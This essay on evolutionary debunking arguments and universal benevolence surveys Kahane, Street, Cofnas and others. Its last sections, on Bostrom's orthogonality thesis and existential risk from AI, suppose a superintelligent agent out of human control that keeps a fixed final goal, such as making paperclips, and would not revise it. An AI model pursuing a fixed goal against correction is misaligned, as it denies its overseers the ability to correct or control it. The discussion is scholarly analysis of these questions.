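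The utilitarian can still say that a world with more well-being is better. But Crisp accepts that talk of actions and reasons may disappear along with the self, and Sidgwick's principle is about what each person is *bound* to do. If the Buddhist view defeats egoism, it may also reduce universal benevolence to a way of ranking outcomes.

### Kahane's dilemma

Universal benevolence does not imply that relief from a headache is part of anyone's good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conceded in their 2012 article that without a theory of well-being the principle is "empty of content", and Kahane bases a dilemma on that concession.

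He argues that if selection explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad. Street had already made this point by asking how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. The explanation doesn't rely on guesses about tribal life, and it works whether or not pain is really bad, so the belief fails de Lazari-Radek and Singer's third test. Such explanations therefore either discredit the belief that pain is bad along with egoism and partiality, or discredit none of them.

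Some views about the good life might pass the test, because selection would hardly have favoured them. Kahane suggests ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian could then maximise contemplation and be indifferent to agony. Kahane doubts that de Lazari-Radek and Singer would take such a theory seriously. But the only plausible ground he sees for rejecting it is the intuition that suffering must be bad, and Singer has spent much of his career criticising people for relying on their intuitions in this way.

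In 2012 de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied only briefly that if evolution can explain away every theory of well-being, it gives none an advantage, and we are left with whatever reasons we already had for preferring one. Kahane objects by returning to his example of the brainwashed cult. If its members had disagreed about *why* their leader is great, they could not simply resume the argument after discovering the brainwashing.

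### Ways out of the dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot plausibly claim that selection produced partiality but not the belief that pain is bad, and Kahane thinks their own argument rules this claim out. Putting oneself first helps a person survive only if he has roughly the right idea of what is good for him. A man who put himself first but believed that broken bones were good for him would not survive long. So selection must have favoured partiality together with familiar beliefs about pain, pleasure and death.

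Another possibility, which Kahane attributes to Parfit, is that reason independently confirms what evolution disposed us to believe about pain. But many people say that reason also confirms partiality, and Sidgwick said that it confirms egoism. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that these views only seem reasonable because of evolution, a sceptic can say the same about the belief that pain is bad. And if they can show by reasoning alone that egoism is mistaken, they do not need the evolutionary argument.

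A "third-factor" reply to Street works differently. It accepts that moral truths did not cause our moral beliefs, but looks for something else that is connected with both and makes them match. Knut Skarsaune's version, which the 2012 article cites in a footnote, uses pain:

1. Selection disposed our ancestors to believe that pain is bad, because avoiding pain helped them survive.
2. Pain is in fact bad.
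3. So selection pushed them towards a true belief, though not because it was true.

Skarsaune says that if pain is not bad, our evaluative beliefs are seriously wrong whatever their origin. David Enoch gives a more general version of this argument, in which survival is good and selection favours beliefs that promote it, so many of those beliefs will be true.

One objection to third-factor replies is that they assume a moral truth in order to defend moral beliefs. Their supporters answer that we also cannot show that perception or mathematics is reliable without relying on some perceptual or mathematical beliefs. Kahane leaves this dispute open, but points out that if it is legitimate to assume a moral truth in this way, anyone can do it. A mother can assume that she owes more to her own children, note that selection disposed her to think so, and conclude that selection led her to the truth.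 Third-factor replies also reject the premise that a belief loses its justification when its source does not track truth, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer need that premise to argue against partiality.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could instead give up moral realism, as Street does. The evolutionary explanation would then undermine neither the belief that pain is bad nor partiality. Universal benevolence would be harder to defend, because it would depend on people's attitudes, most of which are partial. Singer told Kahane in private that he would be inclined towards some form of antirealism if there were no way to resist the debunking argument. Kahane thinks Singer might then have to give up strict impartiality, or at least a key argument for it.

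Finally, someone might say that we notice directly that pain is bad, by feeling it, rather than inferring it. Kahane objects that this would be a quite different source of moral knowledge from the general power of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on. Being aware of a pain, or of what it is like, is also not the same as being aware that it is objectively bad, and selection would have given us a strong tendency to believe that it is bad whenever we are in pain. These objections are serious, but this is the only reply that would not obviously rescue partiality as well, since nobody feels the greater importance of their own children in the way they feel a burn.

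### Whether we hated pain before evolution made injury painful

Bramble (2017) develops a defence of this kind in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. He first separates the belief that pain is bad from the hatred of pain. A creature that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid it, so the belief adds little. The belief might even do harm by making the creature so intent on immediate relief that it neglects its young. A debunker should therefore say that the belief is a by-product of the hatred, and that selection favoured the hatred because it kept our ancestors away from injury.

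Bramble suggests that selection made injury painful by exploiting an existing hatred of pain, rather than making us hate pain. Hating pain protects an animal only if injury hurts, and perhaps injury did not hurt very early creatures. If those creatures already hated pain whenever they felt it, a mutation that made injury painful would have helped its carriers avoid injury, and it would have spread. A realist can say that the hatred was a response to pain's badness, which is so obvious that even simple animals cannot miss it. If so, recognising a moral truth was useful for survival from the start.

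The weak point in Bramble's argument is a third possibility, which he credits to an anonymous reviewer, that the painfulness of injury and the hatred of pain may have evolved together. One hated feeling, set off by many kinds of damage, would be a simpler system than a separate aversion to each threat. Bramble admits that this would debunk the belief that pain is bad, and that he cannot fully address it. He replies that if pain's only function were to be hated, any feeling could have served, whereas pain seems to *deserve* its hatred. But selection would have favored more than a mild wish for the feeling to stop. An animal with a broken leg needs a feeling it cannot ignore, and such a feeling might well seem to deserve hatred whether or not it does. Bramble also concedes that an early hatred of pain might have had a cause unrelated to either the hatred's usefulness or pain's badness.

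### What de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about pain and pleasure

De Lazari-Radek and Singer have also defended the belief that pain is bad. According to *Out Of Their Depth?*, a critical discussion of their view, the defence depends on separating a motivational evaluation of pain, which is clearly a product of evolution, from the normative judgement that pain is bad. The paper argues that the defence fails whether or not the motivation implies the judgement. If it does, evolution has contaminated both. If it doesn't, evolution can still explain the judgement indirectly, because a debunking argument does not require that selection favoured the belief itself.

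Another difficulty is that this defence also seems to rescue partiality, as Kahane predicts. Animals look after their young without any beliefs about obligation, and human parents who love their children hardly need to believe that they owe them more than they owe strangers. So if selection explains only the motive in the case of pain, it seems to explain only the motive in the case of partiality too.

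Direct awareness of pain's badness would avoid that result, but only if pain and pleasure have some feature we can be aware of. In their book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer agreed with Sidgwick that pleasures as different as lying in the sun and following an ingenious argument share no quality of feeling. On their view, both are pleasures because we apprehend them as desirable. They cited the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, who write that the brain paints a "hedonic gloss" onto sensations. Crisp thought that this gloss could itself be a single kind of feeling, and that all pleasures share the quality of feeling good.

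By 2016 Singer and de Lazari-Radek were willing to concede that he may be right. But they saw that a hedonist would then have to explain why this feeling has value, even for someone who does not want it. If the gloss is instead distinguished by people's desire for it, pleasure is again whatever mental state we want for its own sake. That would bring them closer to Street, who holds that pain is bad because of the sufferer's attitude to the sensation. A realist could still say that it is objectively good for people to have the feelings they want, but introspection would not reveal that. Singer and de Lazari-Radek wrote that these problems about pleasure need more work.

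## Whether reasoning agents would converge on benevolence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's answer to Street's charge of coincidence is also a prediction. As Crisp puts it, if universal benevolence is true and reason alone can reveal it, we should expect rational beings, other things equal, to converge on it. "Converge" could mean three different things:

- *Belief:* they would come to accept that everyone's good counts equally.
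- *The good:* they would agree about what a person's good consists in.
- *Action:* they would do what the principle requires.

The prediction covers only belief in the principle of benevolence. The traveller with one painkiller might accept that the stranger's ten hours of headache matter more than her one, and still take the tablet herself. Or she might accept the principle but think that the good is philosophical contemplation, in which case she would want to know which of them was trying to do philosophy before deciding who should have the tablet.

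### The Golden Rule

De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite the Golden Rule as evidence of convergence in belief. They say that leading thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions independently reached similar principles and regarded them as the essence of morality. This is meant to satisfy one of their three tests, which requires independent agreement. But they admit that these principles demand only impartiality, which falls short of universal benevolence.

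That is a large admission, because someone who never treats others in ways he would hate to be treated can still spend all his money on his own family. In *The Golden Rule*, Cofnas (2022) examines the texts and argues that even the claim about impartiality is wrong.

Leviticus forbids revenge against "sons of your people" and tells the reader to love his fellow as himself. Most rabbinic commentators took "fellow" to mean Jews, or only religious Jews. In a Talmudic story, a would-be convert asks the sage Hillel to teach him the whole Torah while he stands on one foot. Hillel tells him not to do to others what he hates, and that the rest is commentary. This looks more like universal benevolence, but Cofnas cites a search of the classic rabbinic literature that found 80 passages declaring one of 15 things, including the sabbath, circumcision and living in Israel, equal to all the Torah or all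 the commandments.

The Hindu epic the *Mahabharata* calls a version of the rule the essence of *dharma*, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer's translation renders as "morality". Cofnas replies that Hindu commentators hardly mention the rule on its own. They write about self-control, non-violence, asceticism and the importance of living by the caste hierarchy, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality.

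Cofnas thinks the rule is central only in Christianity. But in Luke's Gospel it comes with instructions to offer the other cheek and not to ask for stolen goods back. A person who follows these instructions disregards his own good when dealing with someone who abuses him, whereas universal benevolence would give both people's good equal weight. Jesus also says that those who offend God will burn for ever. Cofnas also cites Singer's earlier remark that the New Testament contains no injunction against cruelty to animals.

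De Lazari-Radek and Singer claimed only that the principles are similar, and the texts do all include an appeal to imagine being on the receiving end. Cofnas explains this by saying that moral teachers everywhere wanted people to cooperate, and some noticed that asking people to put themselves in another's place often works because it draws on empathy. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had rejected a similar idea. If the appeal works only by arousing unpleasant feelings, he asked, why not take a tranquilliser and carry on? Cofnas answers that some people do much the same with drink and drugs, and that others feel no pity in the first place. This is fair as psychology, but it doesn't settle whether someone who has dulled his pity still has a reason to stop.

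Crisp agrees that the rules of these traditions are mostly "very distant" from the utilitarian principle. He also points out that an egoist could use the same method, since these traditions widely hold that some self-love is reasonable or even required.

### Thinkers who did reach impartiality

A few religious thinkers did argue for real impartiality, at least among human beings. One was Mozi, who reasoned that all people are equally Heaven's subjects. His view did not catch on. The Confucian philosopher Mencius called him a beast for it, and Confucians came to dominate Chinese philosophy.

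Others were Anglican. In 1712 George Berkeley argued that God, being good, must want the well-being of all people in all nations and ages, and that we should do what God wants, partly because he can reward or punish us forever. John Gay made a similar argument in 1731. He asked how the good of mankind could oblige him to act against his own happiness, such as by laying down his life, and thought that only God could create such an obligation. Cofnas concludes that these thinkers were working out the intentions of a particular divine being rather than taking the point of view of the universe. He says that if their religious beliefs have a natural explanation, so does the impartiality they inferred from them.

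The Anglicans support de Lazari-Radek and Singer more than Cofnas allows, but only on half of the case. Berkeley seems to have found it obvious that a perfectly good being would not prefer one person to another. That is close to Sidgwick's first axiom, with God's point of view in place of the universe's. But the Anglicans count against Sidgwick's second axiom, that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. Like an egoist, Gay thought that without God's rewards a person would have no obligation to do so when it went against his own happiness.

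These thinkers also disagreed about what the good is. Mozi meant material prosperity, a sufficient population and social order, while the Anglicans meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Singer used to think it was the satisfaction of preferences, and now defends pleasure. The principle can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't say what the good is. They also disagreed about whose good counts, since Singer includes animals and the others left them out.

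### Disagreement among equals

A realist can reply that the prediction was only that rational beings would converge *other things being equal*, and they have not been equal. People have strong interests in favouring themselves and, if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, an inherited bias towards doing so. De Lazari-Radek and Singer end their book hopefully, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that people born in the twentieth century, despite its wars, were less likely to die violently than people born in any earlier century. Pinker thinks our ability to reason is a key factor in this improvement. They also draw on the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores across generations.

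Better reasoning may make people less cruel, but reducing the murder rate would take much less than universal benevolence. Ordinary morality also forbids murder, and self-interest usually gives people a reason not to commit it.

Crisp thinks that persistent disagreement should change what philosophers believe. Utilitarians, egoists and deontologists (who think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) have argued for a very long time without settling the matter. He says that if I know of no good reason to think I am a better judge than the people who disagree with me, I should suspend judgement. My view will still *seem* true to me, but I should stop believing that the way things seem to me, rather than to someone else, shows how they are. He would rather pause the contest between moral theories and study why people disagree.

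De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that they have a reason to trust one side more. If evolution explains why partiality seems obvious to their opponents, their opponents are less reliable on this question. This is a good answer, but it can be no stronger than the debunking argument behind it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not regard that argument as decisive, and it works less well against egoism than against partiality. The answer also doesn't address deontologists who object to utilitarianism for reasons unrelated to family or self.

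### Believing the principle and acting on it

Even if every reasoner accepted the principle, they might not act on it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek hold that motivating reasons require a desire but normative reasons do not. So the traveller can have a decisive normative reason to give up her painkiller without any desire to do so.

Their 2014 book narrows this gap. In a passage quoted by Schultz, they write that moral motivation "begins with the rational judgment that an act is right", and that this judgement has "its concomitant desires or impulses". On this account, an agent still needs a desire in order to act, but reason can produce one. Schultz takes their view to be that objective reasons can motivate "to some degree", so the traveller might feel some pull towards handing over the tablet but a stronger pull towards keeping it.

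Psychopaths are an obvious difficulty, since they appear to reason adequately but do not act morally. According to the chapter abstracts collected in *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, the book answers this objection. One possible reply is that psychopaths' reason is defective. Besides drawing valid inferences, reason as de Lazari-Radek and Singer define it includes the ability to reject arbitrary distinctions and the ability to grasp self-evident moral truths. A clever psychopath who lacked either ability would not count as fully rational. But this reply makes the prediction of convergence less surprising, since it builds some moral insight into the definition of rationality.

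### Future Tuesdays

Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays to show that a person's aims can be irrational even when he has his facts right and plans well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer call him "obviously crazy". They think anyone who holds that all reasons derive from present desires has to endorse his choices, and that this is enough to refute the view.

Street defended him in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She asks what such a person would be like. In one version, his feelings change at midnight. As Davies retells it, the man books his Tuesday operation with the dentist knowing that he will be desperate to cancel it that day. He doesn't mind that either, because the inconvenience will also fall on a Tuesday. If the dentist's anaesthetic is always late on Tuesdays, he could go on booking and cancelling for ever. A blog post, *Against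 a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), reports Street's diagnosis that the man's earlier and later selves are effectively at war. That makes it hard to say which of them is irrational.

In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, remains indifferent to his pain on the Tuesday itself. An odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Street thinks that once we imagine him in detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

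The objection in the blog post is that Indy seems sane because he isn't really suffering on Tuesdays. Suppose he had to choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, and the machine causing the Tuesday pain would also make him believe it was Wednesday, so that his detachment couldn't protect him. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday's suffering after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's original character.

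This shows that Indy is not the person Parfit had in mind. But the verdict on the person he did have in mind is still an intuition, and Davies thinks evolution can explain it. A creature indifferent to stretches of its own future would not survive long, while one that felt it had *objective* reasons to look after itself would be better at resisting temptation and getting through periods of apathy. If that is at all plausible, the intuition fails de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own test.

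The "ideally coherent eccentrics" in the subtitle of Street's paper are people whose values are bizarre but consistent. A perfectly consistent Caligula who values torturing people for fun is a nastier example than Indy. If value depends on a person's own attitudes, as Street holds, it is hard to see what mistake Caligula is making, and more reasoning need not lead him to benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that he is badly mistaken, but they too would need some reason to expect him to notice the mistake and then to care.

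### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses Parfit's example in a discussion of artificial agents. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Exceptions include a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, or one that can alter itself and badly wants to be stupid.

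Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational, because he needs only the weaker claim that the man could be very intelligent.

Bostrom treats moral truth in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand, and understanding them is enough to motivate anyone, the thesis could still be true. An agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever further ability reveals moral facts, in which case agents would not converge even in their moral beliefs. Bostrom also points out that an agent might share the belief without acting on it, because its other desires could be stronger than the motivation the belief produced.

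An objection to the thesis must therefore show that agents who are intelligent in Bostrom's narrow sense would converge in how they act. Moral realism is not enough to show this. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from realism, which its author considers about 85% likely. But a realist can accept Bostrom's thesis, for example by holding that moral facts give every agent normative reasons but fail to motivate some agents. To show that intelligent agents would be kind, and not merely impartial, the objector must also show that they would agree about what is good. An impartial agent that saw nothing bad in pain would have no reason to relieve it.

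An objector would get the most help from de Lazari-Radek and Singer's idea that reason comes as a package, so that the ability to plan brings moral insight with it. But they offer this as a hypothesis about how human reason evolved, and they are not sure of it even in the human case. They concede that evolution tends to work piecemeal, and that mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain. They write that their argument would be undermined if research showed that there is no package.

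Bostrom's thesis also concerns only what is possible, while de Lazari-Radek and Singer predict what is likely, so both could be right. Most reasoners might come to accept benevolence even though a brilliant agent could care only about counting grains of sand. Another forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticises people who defend the claim about possibility and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

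### Whether an intelligent agent would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. They object to an argument that combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this claim concerns *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. Humans can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a generally superintelligent agent couldn't do the same.

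In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that a reasoning agent could change its final goal, but rarely would. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips might ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it would usually keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful agent offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, but its reason would still be to get more paperclips.

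The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't see that some things matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did see this and changed course, then making paperclips had never really been its final goal. That follows from what he means by a final goal, but it leaves open whether an agent could be that intelligent and still have a goal that no criticism could change. On de Lazari-Radek and Singer's account of reason, an agent can judge a goal by a standard that does not come from its goals, such as whether the goal rests on an arbitrary distinction. Häggström says that the possibility of moral realism leaves some of these issues unsettled.

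Human beings are the only example either side has. Müller and Cannon point out that people do revise their goals on ethical grounds, but Häggström suspects that people change their goals because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, not because they are especially intelligent. Bostrom allows that an agent might change its final goals if it already wanted to be a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Many of the people who have reasoned their way to a wider concern for others probably already wanted something like this and had a good deal of ordinary sympathy, so it is difficult to tell how much their reasoning contributed.
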